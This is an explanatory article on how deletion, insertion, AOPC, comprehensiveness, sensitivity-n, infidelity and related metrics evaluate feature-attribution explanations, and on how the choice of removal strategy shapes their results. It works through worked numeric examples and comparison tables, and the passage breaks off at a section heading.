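# What deletion, insertion and related metrics measure when they score feature-importance explanations

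## Feature-importance explanations and what it means to remove a feature

A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each feature of an input for its influence on a model's prediction. The features may be the columns of a patient record, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. The model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a number, such as the probability of a disease. The attribution is a list of d scores. A positive score normally means that the feature raised the model's output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered it. Local attributions explain a single prediction, while global ones describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

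Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, used four attribution methods to explain one positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes from a table of medical measurements. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, gave the patient's glucose level the largest positive score and gave body mass index (BMI) a negative one. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input, gave both glucose and BMI positive scores. A doctor who saw only the SHAP scores would conclude that the patient's BMI counted against the diagnosis, but would conclude the opposite from the Integrated Gradients scores.

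For images, an attribution is usually a heat map over pixels or patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. To test whether a classifier relied on the person, one can remove the person from the picture and run the model again. One can test the dog's snout in the same way.

### Why there is rarely a right answer to check against

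When two attributions disagree about BMI, we have no known correct score to compare them with, because we do not know which features are in fact important to a model (Yang, 2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*). Human labels do not solve this problem. A person can outline the bird in a photograph, but the classifier may have used the background, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out. Comparing the explanation with the outline would then count a correct explanation as wrong.

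*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth. The first is the process that produced the data, including which features determine the label. The second is the model's own behaviour, meaning which features influence its output, whether or not it has learned the right relationship. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful explanation gives the grass a high score, even though the grass does not determine the label.

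Researchers do construct a reference answer in some special cases. For linear models, some benchmarks take the coefficients as the true importances. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every input, so these benchmarks favor a single fixed explanation, when local explanations should vary. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use synthetic data instead, building on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with separable parts such as beaks and wings. A researcher deletes the wings from the scene, runs the model again, and takes the drop in its output as the true importance of the wings. The synthetic scene makes it possible to remove a part without leaving a hole or smear in the picture, but "importance" still means the effect of removing something.

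### Why removal needs a rule

The idea of judging a cause by taking it away is much older than machine learning. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference and to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactuals, in which people imagine an event away and ask whether the outcome would have changed. Applying this idea to a trained model is difficult in practice because the function f expects all d values. Most models cannot process a patient record with no BMI entry, for example. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers before transformers, applies its filters to a complete rectangle of pixels and cannot skip missing ones.

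The analyst has to decide what the model receives in place of the missing values. The removal strategy is the rule for computing a model's output when some features count as absent; papers also call it a baseline, an imputer or an occlusion strategy. The value function v(S) is the model's output, or its loss, when only the features in the set S are present. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the ordinary prediction or its loss, and v(∅) is the output or loss when the model has no information about this particular input. With d features there are 2^d possible sets S, and everything that follows either fills in or condenses the values of v for these sets. Covert and colleagues also require that v(S) not depend on the values of the absent features, since otherwise those features are still partly present.

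Filling the gap left by a removed feature creates a new input, which may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The model's output on such an input may be unreliable. Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph and passed the result to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they had covered. This happened whether they covered the most relevant regions, the least relevant ones or random ones, because the network was reacting to the black squares. Across many photographs, once they had covered a quarter of the image, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

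Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the same fault in a medical model. Their classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but when they set irrelevant regions of the scan to zero, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Comparing outputs with and without a region therefore mixes the effect of losing that region's information with the model's reaction to an odd-looking input. Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal because they process an image as a set of separate patches, and the unwanted patches can be left out altogether. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

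### The removal strategies

The strategies differ in what question the resulting v(S) answers. Suppose that glucose stays and BMI goes.

The analyst can overwrite BMI with a fixed value, such as zero or the dataset's mean, and compute f(glucose, constant). This gives the model's output for a patient with the same glucose level and exactly that BMI. No living person has a BMI of zero. The mean is more plausible, but Covert and colleagues show that it can replace a proper average of the model's outputs only if the features are independent and the model is linear. A feature that already equals the constant always gets a score of zero, because overwriting it changes nothing. This happens to the BMI of a patient with an average BMI under mean replacement, and to a black pixel under black replacement, even where the blackness is informative. The choice of constant also matters a good deal. Jain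 and colleagues ran the same explanation method, LIME, with eight different fill colours on ResNet-50, and the most important regions agreed across colours hardly more than they would for random explanations.

*Blur.* For images, one can smooth a region until its fine detail disappears and see what the model outputs without that detail. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the features, because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. A large object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

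*Marginal removal* replaces the absent features with values drawn without regard to the features that remain. To remove a patient's BMI but keep their glucose, the analyst pastes in the BMI of each person in the dataset in turn and averages the model's outputs, which gives v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_absent)]. This measures the model's average response when BMI is set at random from outside. It is equivalent to averaging over many fixed replacements from the data, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. Some of the resulting records will be impossible, such as a seventeen-year-old with a doctorate in a census table, so the problem of out-of-distribution inputs remains.

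*Conditional removal* averages the model's output over the distribution of the absent features given the features that remain: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If only the patient's glucose level is known, this is the output to expect from the model. Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. Covert and colleagues prove that if a model's output estimates a probability or an expected value, conditional removal is the only way to extend it to partial inputs that is consistent with the laws of probability for a given data distribution.

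Conditional removal can, however, give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. For example, a table might list each person's weight in both kilograms and pounds, while the model uses only the kilograms. Marginal removal gives the pounds column no credit, because changing it never changes the output. Conditional removal can give it a positive score, because knowing the pounds determines the kilograms and hence the prediction. Covert and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of method as a matter of purpose. In their view, conditional removal suits an auditor looking for the hidden influence of a sensitive attribute, or a scientist who wants to learn about the data, while marginal removal suits someone who wants to know how the model calculates. *InstaSHAP* (2025) is less neutral, arguing that fixed-value and marginal removal overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of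 the statistics of the data.

*Surrogate model.* Conditional averages are hard to estimate when there are many features, because few or no rows of the dataset match a given patient exactly. One solution is to train a second model to reproduce the original model's predictions from inputs with features missing. Covert and colleagues prove that with the usual loss functions the ideal surrogate gives exactly the conditional average. The surrogate therefore estimates the same quantity as conditional removal, but it is a different network with its own errors. The training procedure must pick the missing features without regard to the input, because otherwise the pattern of gaps can carry information about the answer.

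*Separately trained models.* Finally, one can train a new model for every set S, using only the features in S. This shows how well one could have predicted the outcome if BMI had never been available. The result no longer describes the original model, although if all the models were perfect, their predictions would again equal the conditional averages. The number of models doubles with each extra feature, which rules this strategy out for images.

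Covert and colleagues compared most of these strategies on census data with 12 features, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With so few features, they could train a separate model for each of the 4,096 feature subsets, and they used the resulting explanations as the reference. Across 256 people, the surrogate came closest on average, though it occasionally made large errors. Marginal removal was usually less close, and default values tended to give very different explanations. The comparison shows which strategies approximate conditional removal well, but it can't show that conditional removal is more faithful to the original model, because the reference already assumes it.

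### The three choices behind 26 methods

An explanation needs more than a removal strategy. Covert and colleagues describe 26 published methods, many of which seemed unrelated at first, by how each removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. A method can combine any removal strategy with any model behaviour and any way of summarising influence.

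v(S) measures the chosen behaviour, which may be the prediction itself, typically the probability of one class. It may also be the negative loss on a single input, so that v(S) rises as informative features are added, or the negative average loss over a dataset, in which case the explanation is global.

*Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), a set of lecture slides, introduces the framework with two seemingly dissimilar methods. Occlusion replaces one patch of an image with zeros and records the change in the prediction. A permutation test, which statisticians developed for random forests, shuffles one column of a table and records how much the model's accuracy falls. The methods differ in the framework's first two choices, how to remove a feature and which model behavior to measure, but share the third, since both score a feature by the effect of removing it alone. The table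 lists them with three other well-known methods.

| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it analyses | How it summarises influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| LIME, for images | Fixed values, such as grey | One prediction | Fit an additive model |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Mean when included |
| SHAP | Conditional; marginal in the common KernelSHAP version | One prediction | Shapley value |
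| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature |

LIME's version for tables removes features differently, replacing each absent value with a draw from a distribution that depends on the original value. Like blurring, this keeps some information about the absent feature.

### From v(S) to a score for each feature

The summary technique is the rule that turns the values of v(S) for many sets S into one score per feature. Five such rules matter for the metrics. D denotes the set of all features.

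| Summary technique | Score of feature i | x₁x₂ | max(x₁, x₂) | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | v(D) − v(D without i) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Include one feature | v({i}) − v(∅) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean when included | Average of v(S) over random sets S that contain i | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf value | Average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all sets S without i | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | Average contribution of i over all orders in which features can enter | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

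Each of the last three columns shows the techniques' scores on a tiny model whose inputs all equal 1, with zeros replacing removed features. Within each model, a technique gives every feature the same score, so the table lists that score once.

The product x₁x₂ is a case that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through. Neither feature achieves anything alone: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 1. There are two orders in which the features can enter. If feature 1 enters first, it contributes v({1}) − v(∅) = 0. If it enters after feature 2, it contributes v({1, 2}) − v({2}) = 1. The Shapley value is the average of 0 and 1, which is 1/2, and by symmetry feature 2 gets 1/2 as well. For d features the general formula is

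φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Scoring features by removing or including them one at a time takes only about one evaluation per feature, but removal tests each feature only with all the others present, and inclusion tests it only with all the others absent. In max(x₁, x₂), either feature suffices, so removing one changes nothing and both score zero, as if neither mattered. Inclusion gives both features a score of zero in the product x₁x₂, because neither has an effect without the other. Shapley and Banzhaf values avoid these problems by averaging a feature's effect over many sets of other features.

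The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, while the Shapley value's weights depend on set size. With three features, the Shapley value gives weight 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to each set with one other feature, and 1/3 to the set with both others. Shapley values always add up to v(D) − v(∅), so they divide the whole effect among the features. In the three-way product they add up to 1, the full output, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4. Because Shapley values account for the whole effect, Covert and colleagues regard them as the most complete of these summaries, though they allow that the Banzhaf value may suit some uses better. Calculating either value exactly requires all 2^d sets, so in practice both are estimated by sampling.

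Of the five techniques, only the mean when included measures a level rather than a difference. RISE computes it by keeping each region of the image with probability one half, running the model on many such masked images, and averaging the outputs for the images that kept a given region. A region that has no effect on the output still gets a positive score whenever the average output is positive. With these masks, however, the Banzhaf value equals twice the difference between a feature's mean when included and the overall mean of v. Exact calculations would thus rank the features identically under either technique, though estimates from a limited sample can rank them differently. LIME fits an additive model to the values v(S) by weighted linear regression. Covert and colleagues show that, without LIME's usual penalty term, particular weights make its coefficients equal to Shapley values, Banzhaf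 values, or the scores from removing or including one feature.

No summary technique can correct for the removal strategy it relies on. Sarpong and Commey change only the replacement values in their example, from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Feature 1 now equals its replacement, so the scores move from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), although the model and prediction are the same. The choices of removal strategy and summary technique also interact. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and are 0 or 1 equally often. Under marginal removal, taking one feature out of the product lowers the expected output from 1 to 1/2. Under conditional removal, the expected output stays at 1 because the remaining feature determines the missing one. The score from removing one feature is therefore 1/2 in the marginal case and 0 in the conditional case, but the Shapley value is 1/4 in both. Sarpong and Commey conclude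 that every feature-attribution method relies on assumptions, which should be reported with the scores.

### Metrics that remove features

The standard test of an attribution removes features in order of their stated importance, or adds them to an empty input in that order, and tracks the model's output. Running the test requires choosing what replaces the removed features, whether to record the prediction or the loss, and how to summarize the resulting curve as one number. The same three choices define an explanation method, and the test shares the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. Jain and colleagues ranked the regions of images by four different explanations, one of them random, and blacked out the top regions for a ResNet-50. The predictions changed at about the same rate under all four rankings, so the test did not distinguish the real explanations from the random one.

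The way a metric removes features can also bias it towards particular explanations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods under the deletion metric depends heavily on the replacement value, so someone could choose the value to favour a particular method. Rawal and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a metric should not share the assumptions of the explanations it evaluates. But any metric that removes features must use some removal strategy. On images of handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues found that metrics that replaced pixels with zeros favoured explanations that did the same, while metrics that removed pixels with a surrogate model favoured explanations built on the surrogate.

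## The standard metrics, written as removal procedures

The metrics in this section run a trained model on altered copies of an input and compare the outputs with what an attribution would lead us to expect. Unlike metrics such as ROAR, they do not retrain the model. Because they all remove features, we can write them in terms of the value function v(S), which shows where two metrics differ and where they compute the same thing under different names.

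Let aᵢ be the score of feature i, and let Tₖ be the set of the k highest-scoring features, so that T₀ is empty and T_d is the full set D. The set D∖Tₖ contains the remaining features. The deletion curve is the sequence v(D∖T₀), v(D∖T₁), …, v(D∖T_d), which starts at the ordinary prediction v(D) and ends at v(∅). The insertion curve is v(T₀), v(T₁), …, v(T_d), which starts at v(∅) and ends at v(D).

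### Pixel flipping and the area over the perturbation curve

Pixel flipping began with black-and-white images. The evaluator turns black pixels white and white pixels black, in the order of importance given by the explanation, and tracks the fall in the classifier's score. A flipped pixel still reveals its original value, so flipping is not removal in the sense of Covert and colleagues.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

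1. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by the heat map.
2. Overwrite the top square with random values, each equally likely, and record the score of the predicted class.
3. Overwrite the next square, leaving the earlier damage in place, and continue until L squares are gone.
4. Average the drops in the score.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

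AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ v(D) − v(D∖Tₖ) ], summed over k = 0, …, L,

which they then averaged over all the test images. Higher is better. They set L to 100, which destroys 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times with fresh noise on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They stopped early because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions, so this AOPC does not depend on how a heat map orders the remaining 84% of the picture. They chose random noise because, in their view, a region is highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

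An AOPC value means little without the value for a random order on the same images and model. On ImageNet photographs, which mostly show distinct objects, the heat maps beat a random order by a much wider margin than on two datasets of scenes. Samek and colleagues explain that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so removing random squares also lowers the classifier's score. On one of the scene datasets, heat maps made from raw gradients did worse than a random order. The same classifier's gradients initially did clearly better than random on the other scene dataset, whose images were more like its training data. A low AOPC can therefore result from images that differ from the model's training data, as well as from a fault in the explanation method.

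### Deletion and insertion

The most common metrics today come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the paper that also introduced the explanation method of that name. For deletion, they removed pixels from most to least important and plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve:

Deletion AUC = 1/d × Σ ½ [ v(D∖Tₖ₋₁) + v(D∖Tₖ) ], summed over k = 1, …, d.

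A lower deletion AUC is better, because removing the pixels that a good explanation ranks highest makes the probability drop sharply early on. Insertion starts from an image without detail and restores pixels in the same order. Insertion AUC has the same formula with Tₖ in place of D∖Tₖ, and higher is better.

Deletion AUC and AOPC are nearly the same metric. AOPC equals v(D) minus the average height of the first L + 1 points of the deletion curve. If L covers all the features and the removal strategy is the same, the two metrics order any set of explanations identically, because the curves for all rankings share their end points. In practice, they differ in when they stop removing features and in whether they replace them with noise or a constant.

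A single score for a whole curve can hide how two rankings differ along it. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) removed pixels one at a time from a handwritten zero, following rankings from occlusion and Integrated Gradients. The occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Occlusion was better at finding the few pixels that matter on their own, while Integrated Gradients was better at finding pixels that matter together. Which ranking scores better on area therefore depends on how many pixels the evaluator removes.

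Petsiuk and colleagues removed features differently for deletion and insertion. For insertion, they started with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpened regions in order of importance. They avoided a plain grey or black canvas because the edge of a restored region can affect the classification. If the first region is oval, for example, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon with high confidence. Blur removes most fine detail without creating such sharp edges, and all the methods they tested scored higher with it.

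For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant. They want the classifier to lose the class as quickly as possible, and blurring a small region does little to achieve this because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse shapes that survive in the blur. Both arguments are reasonable, but they conflict, because every deletion image contains the sharp edges that blurring was meant to keep out of insertion. A fast fall in the deletion curve can therefore come from lost evidence or from these edges.

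### Insertion is removal from the other end

Suppose both metrics use the same removal strategy. Removing the j least important features leaves the d − j most important ones, so the output is v(T_{d−j}). As j goes from 0 to d, the output runs through v(T_d), v(T_{d−1}), …, v(T₀), which is the insertion curve read backwards, so the area under it is the same. A high insertion AUC therefore means the output stays high while the supposedly unimportant features are removed.

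By the same reasoning, the deletion AUC of a ranking equals the insertion AUC of its reverse if both metrics use the same removal strategy. The reversed ranking puts the least important feature first, so its top d − k features are exactly the set D∖Tₖ of the original ranking. Reporting both metrics then gives the same kind of curve measured from opposite ends of the ranking. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) presents them this way, with one curve for masking the most important pixels first and another for masking the least important first. The identity does not apply to the original pair of metrics, because their removal strategies differ. Insertion on a blurred canvas is the reverse of gradually blurring the least important pixels, while the deletion metric blacks or greys pixels out.

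The identity also helps in judging an argument for preferring deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the original image, which is the kind of input the model is used to, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black image. With one removal strategy, both curves cover the full range between those two images and include one set of every size, so the argument holds only for the part of each curve where a good explanation gets its score. A good deletion curve drops during the first few removals, when the images are still close to the original, whereas a good insertion curve rises while the images are still mostly blank.

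The two metrics may also favor different styles of heat map. The same paper tested its own explanation method on 1,000 photographs, using finer and coarser grids. Insertion scores improved with coarser grids, and deletion scores improved as the maps became sharper. The paper attributes the insertion result to spread-out maps bringing in secondary evidence early. But *TimeREISE* (2022), which applied both metrics to time series, found that noisy, spiky maps did better on insertion. The two papers used different data and different starting points (a black image and a series of mean values), so neither result supports a general rule about sharpness.

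### A model in which the replacement value decides the winner

The next example uses the model f = 2a + b, with inputs a = 1 and b = 3, so f = 5. There are two possible rankings, a first or b first.

If deletion replaces a feature with zero, deleting b first leaves a = 1 and b = 0, and the output falls from 5 to 2. Deleting a as well brings it to 0. Deleting a first leaves a = 0 and b = 3, and the output falls from 5 to 3, then to 0 when b is deleted. Deleting b first is therefore better.

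Now suppose the replacements are the dataset means, a = 0 and b = 2.5. Deleting a first leaves a = 0 and b = 3, so the output is 3, and deleting b as well brings it to 2.5. Deleting b first leaves a = 1 and b = 2.5, so the output is 4.5, and deleting a as well brings it to 2.5. This time, the ranking that puts a first scores better. The table adds the insertion curves for the same rankings.

| Replacements | Ranking | Deletion outputs | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion outputs | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
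|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | b, a | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 3, 5 | 2.75 |
| Zeros | a, b | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.25 |
| Means | a, b | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.375 | 2.5, 4.5, 5 | 4.125 |
| Means | b, a | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.125 | 2.5, 3, 5 | 3.375 |

Insertion agrees with deletion in both cases. With zeros, the ranking b, a has an insertion AUC of 2.75, which equals the deletion AUC of a, b, as the identity implies.

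In a linear model, removing a feature lowers the output by the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its replacement. For a, this is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 under both strategies. For b, it is 3 − 0 = 3 with zeros but only 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 with means. So b accounts for most of the output relative to a blank record but little relative to an average one, because its value is close to its mean.

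Neither out-of-distribution inputs nor feature interactions cause this reversal, because the model is a known linear formula that is as reliable at zero as anywhere else and has no interactions. A better-behaved model or more test data would not remove the problem. The evaluator has to decide which comparison the explanation is meant to describe.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text often ask for a rationale, meaning a set of words that supports a prediction, instead of a score for every word. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of seven text datasets and defined two metrics for a rationale R:

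Comprehensiveness = v(D) − v(D∖R)

Sufficiency = v(D) − v(R)

Here v is the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in v from deleting the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop in v from deleting everything except the rationale, so lower is better, despite the name. Because the words are deleted, there is no replacement value to choose, but the remaining words may no longer form a sentence.

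To apply these metrics to an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scoring words as the rationale (R = Tₖ). Comprehensiveness measures the drop at one point of the deletion curve, and sufficiency measures the shortfall at one point of the insertion curve. They set k for each dataset to the average length of its human-marked rationales. Since any single k is somewhat arbitrary, they also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and call this version AOPC after Samek and colleagues.

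With a single k, the scores don't depend on how words are ranked within the rationale or outside it. The averaged version is only slightly more sensitive to ranking. In a review of 1,000 words, shuffling ranks 101 to 200 among themselves would change neither score, nor would shuffling the bottom half of the ranking.

As with the image metrics, these scores need to be compared with those from a random ranking. For a model that judges film reviews, word scores from LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. On a dataset of medical trial reports, where the model was much less accurate, attention weights did no better than random scores on comprehensiveness (−0.002 compared with −0.001).

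Both metrics can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after the rationale is removed, which counts against the explanation. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, as happened on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where LIME's sufficiency was −0.154. Because lower sufficiency is better, a negative score counts as better than an exact match with the original prediction. Rationales can therefore score better by leaving out evidence against the predicted answer, even when that evidence affected the model's prediction.

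Two related metrics use noise instead of deletion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) include them among the eight metrics they rewrite in a common form in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top k features and takes the average absolute change in the prediction, so higher is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds the noise to all the other features instead, so lower is better. Both are averaged over several values of k. Because the change is absolute, a feature counts equally whether disturbing it raises or lowers the output. The noise is added to the feature's original value, so a disturbed feature is still partly present.

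### Sensitivity-n

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Covert and Lee (2022) point out in *Evaluating XAI* that any change to the scores that preserves this order leaves the result unchanged. In the two-feature model, the scores (2, 3), (0.01, 100) and (−8, −7) all rank b first, so they get identical curves. Only the first pair gives each feature's contribution relative to zero. The second makes b ten thousand times as important as a, and the third has both features lowering the output. A reader who looks at the colours of a heat map or the lengths of bars in a chart relies on information that these metrics do not test.

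Ancona and colleagues proposed a property that does involve the sizes. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features, the scores add up to the effect of removing the whole set:

Σ aᵢ over i in S = v(D) − v(D∖S).

Scores from removing one feature at a time satisfy sensitivity-1 by definition. Sensitivity-d requires the scores to add up to v(D) − v(∅), as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores do. No attribution can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe interactions.

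Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method satisfies it. For a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, replaced those features with zeros, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the drops in output. They averaged this over about a thousand inputs and repeated it for values of n from 1 up to roughly 80% of the features. A higher correlation is better, and the maximum is 1. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as n grew. For a shallow, nearly linear network that classified film reviews, all the methods stayed close to the maximum at almost every n.

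A correlation still ignores some of the information in the sizes of the scores. Doubling every score doubles every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged. If every set has n features, adding 100 to every score adds 100n to every sum, so all of an attribution's negative scores can become positive without changing the correlation. Covert and Lee describe a version that mixes sets of different sizes. In that version, adding a constant can change the correlation because larger sets gain more from it, but doubling the scores still makes no difference.

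Their version also correlates v(S) with the scores of the features that remain, whereas Ancona and colleagues use the scores of the removed features. The choice makes no difference when all the sets are the same size. The scores in S add up to the total minus the scores outside S, and v(S) equals v(D) minus the drop. Switching between the versions therefore reverses the sign of both quantities, so keeping n features gives the same correlation as removing the other d − n. Faithfulness correlation, another of the eight metrics listed by Shanklin and colleagues, is the same calculation for sets of one size, with any fixed replacement value in place of zero.

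### Infidelity

Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error, and so it does depend on the absolute sizes of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ].

I is a random change to the input, φ is the attribution, and I·φ is the sum over the features of each change times its score. The attribution thus predicts how far the output will fall when the input moves by I, and the metric averages the squared error of that prediction. Lower is better. If I moves the features in a random set S to their replacement values rᵢ and leaves the rest alone, the formula becomes

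INFD = E[ ( Σ φᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) over i in S − [ v(D) − v(D∖S) ] )² ],

which compares the same two quantities as sensitivity-n.

The scores φᵢ are slopes (changes in output per unit of input), while the other metrics take contributions, which are slopes multiplied by xᵢ − rᵢ. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, even though most of the capital comes from the first, with contributions of $105,000 and $10,000.

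In the model f = 2a + b, the slopes are 2 and 1. They predict every change in the output exactly, so their infidelity is zero whether the replacements are zeros or means. Yet they rank a first, which is the worse deletion order when the replacements are zeros. The results on the two metrics differ only because of the attribution's units. The opposite mistake is to enter the contributions (2, 3) into the infidelity formula as though they were slopes. The predicted drop from changing b from 3 to zero is then 3 × 3 = 9, when the true drop is 3. Yeh and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of score separately.

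The distribution of I plays the part that the removal strategy and the choice of sets play elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues show that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit of the output changes to the input changes, and that different distributions lead to different well-known methods:

- If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution gives the occlusion scores.
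- If I moves one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best attribution is the gradient.
- If I zeroes random sets of features with the weights from the Shapley formula, the best attribution gives the Shapley values.

(For occlusion and Shapley values, multiplying φ by the input gives the familiar scores.) The choice of I thus largely determines which method scores best. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from handwritten digits, an attribution they had fitted to exactly those changes had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. With the Shapley weights, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

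A narrow choice of I makes the metric a weak test of the scores. Suppose I always moves the whole input to zero, which is the change (1, 3) in the two-feature model. Infidelity is then zero whenever φ₁ + 3φ₂ = 5. The true slopes (2, 1) satisfy this condition, but so do the scores (5, 0), which give b no influence. Infidelity is also measured in squared units of the output, so its size depends on the model's scale. Integrated Gradients scored about 16 on one set of small photographs and 0.24 on ImageNet, but this difference does not show that it explained the ImageNet model better.

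Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution when the input is perturbed slightly. Max-sensitivity is unrelated to sensitivity-n, despite the similar name, and removes no features. Lower is better, but an attribution method that gives the same scores for every input gets a perfect zero regardless of the model.

### The choices each metric makes

The table lists the removal strategy and the model behaviour that each metric uses in its standard form. The second-to-last column shows how much of the attribution affects the result.

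| Metric | Removal strategy | Behaviour measured | Sets of features kept | What it uses from the scores | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Uniform random noise | Class score | D∖Tₖ, for the first L steps | Ranking of the top L | Higher |
| Deletion AUC | Constant value | Class probability | D∖Tₖ, for all k | Ranking | Lower |
| Insertion AUC | Blur | Class probability | Tₖ, for all k | Ranking | Higher |
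| Comprehensiveness | Deleting words | Class probability | D∖Tₖ, for one k or five | Which features are in the top k | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Deleting words | Class probability | Tₖ, for one k or five | Which features are in the top k | Lower |
| PGI | Noise added to the original values | Absolute change in probability | D∖Tₖ, for several k | Which features are in each top k | Higher |
| PGU | Noise added to the original values | Absolute change in probability | Tₖ, for several k | Which features are in each top k | Lower |
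| Sensitivity-n | Zeros | Class output | Random sets of size d − n | Sizes, apart from scale and a shared constant | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | Any fixed value | Class output | Random sets of one size | Sizes, apart from scale and a shared constant | Higher |
| Infidelity | Any chosen change I | Model output | Depends on I | Sizes | Lower |

Metrics that follow a ranking test very few of the possible sets of features. With 12 features, a deletion curve uses 13 of the 4,096 sets. If two explanations rank the features differently, the metric scores them on mostly different altered inputs. Sensitivity-n and infidelity can test every explanation on the same random sets.

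Researchers often keep the removal procedure but change which model behaviour they measure. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) draws deletion and insertion curves for object detectors, which output boxes and labels. It therefore measures how similar the detector's output on the altered image is to the original detection. Covert and Lee expect the choice between probability, log-probability and accuracy to matter little compared with the choice of removal strategy.

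For a single input, their expectation holds as long as the curves do not cross. If one deletion curve lies below another at every step, it still does after any increasing transformation, including the logarithm. If the curves cross, the transformation can reverse their ranking. Suppose one explanation lowers the class probability to 0.50 and then 0.01, and a second lowers it to 0.30 and then 0.10, with the same start and end. The second has the lower average probability over these two steps, 0.20 against 0.255. The first has the lower average log probability, because the gap between 0.10 and 0.01 is larger on the log scale than the gap between 0.50 and 0.30.

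Accuracy, which *TimeREISE* uses, is a coarser measure. It changes only when the model's top class changes from right to wrong or back. If removing a feature lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same, and the explanation gets no credit for ranking that feature first.

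## What the mathematics says the curves reward

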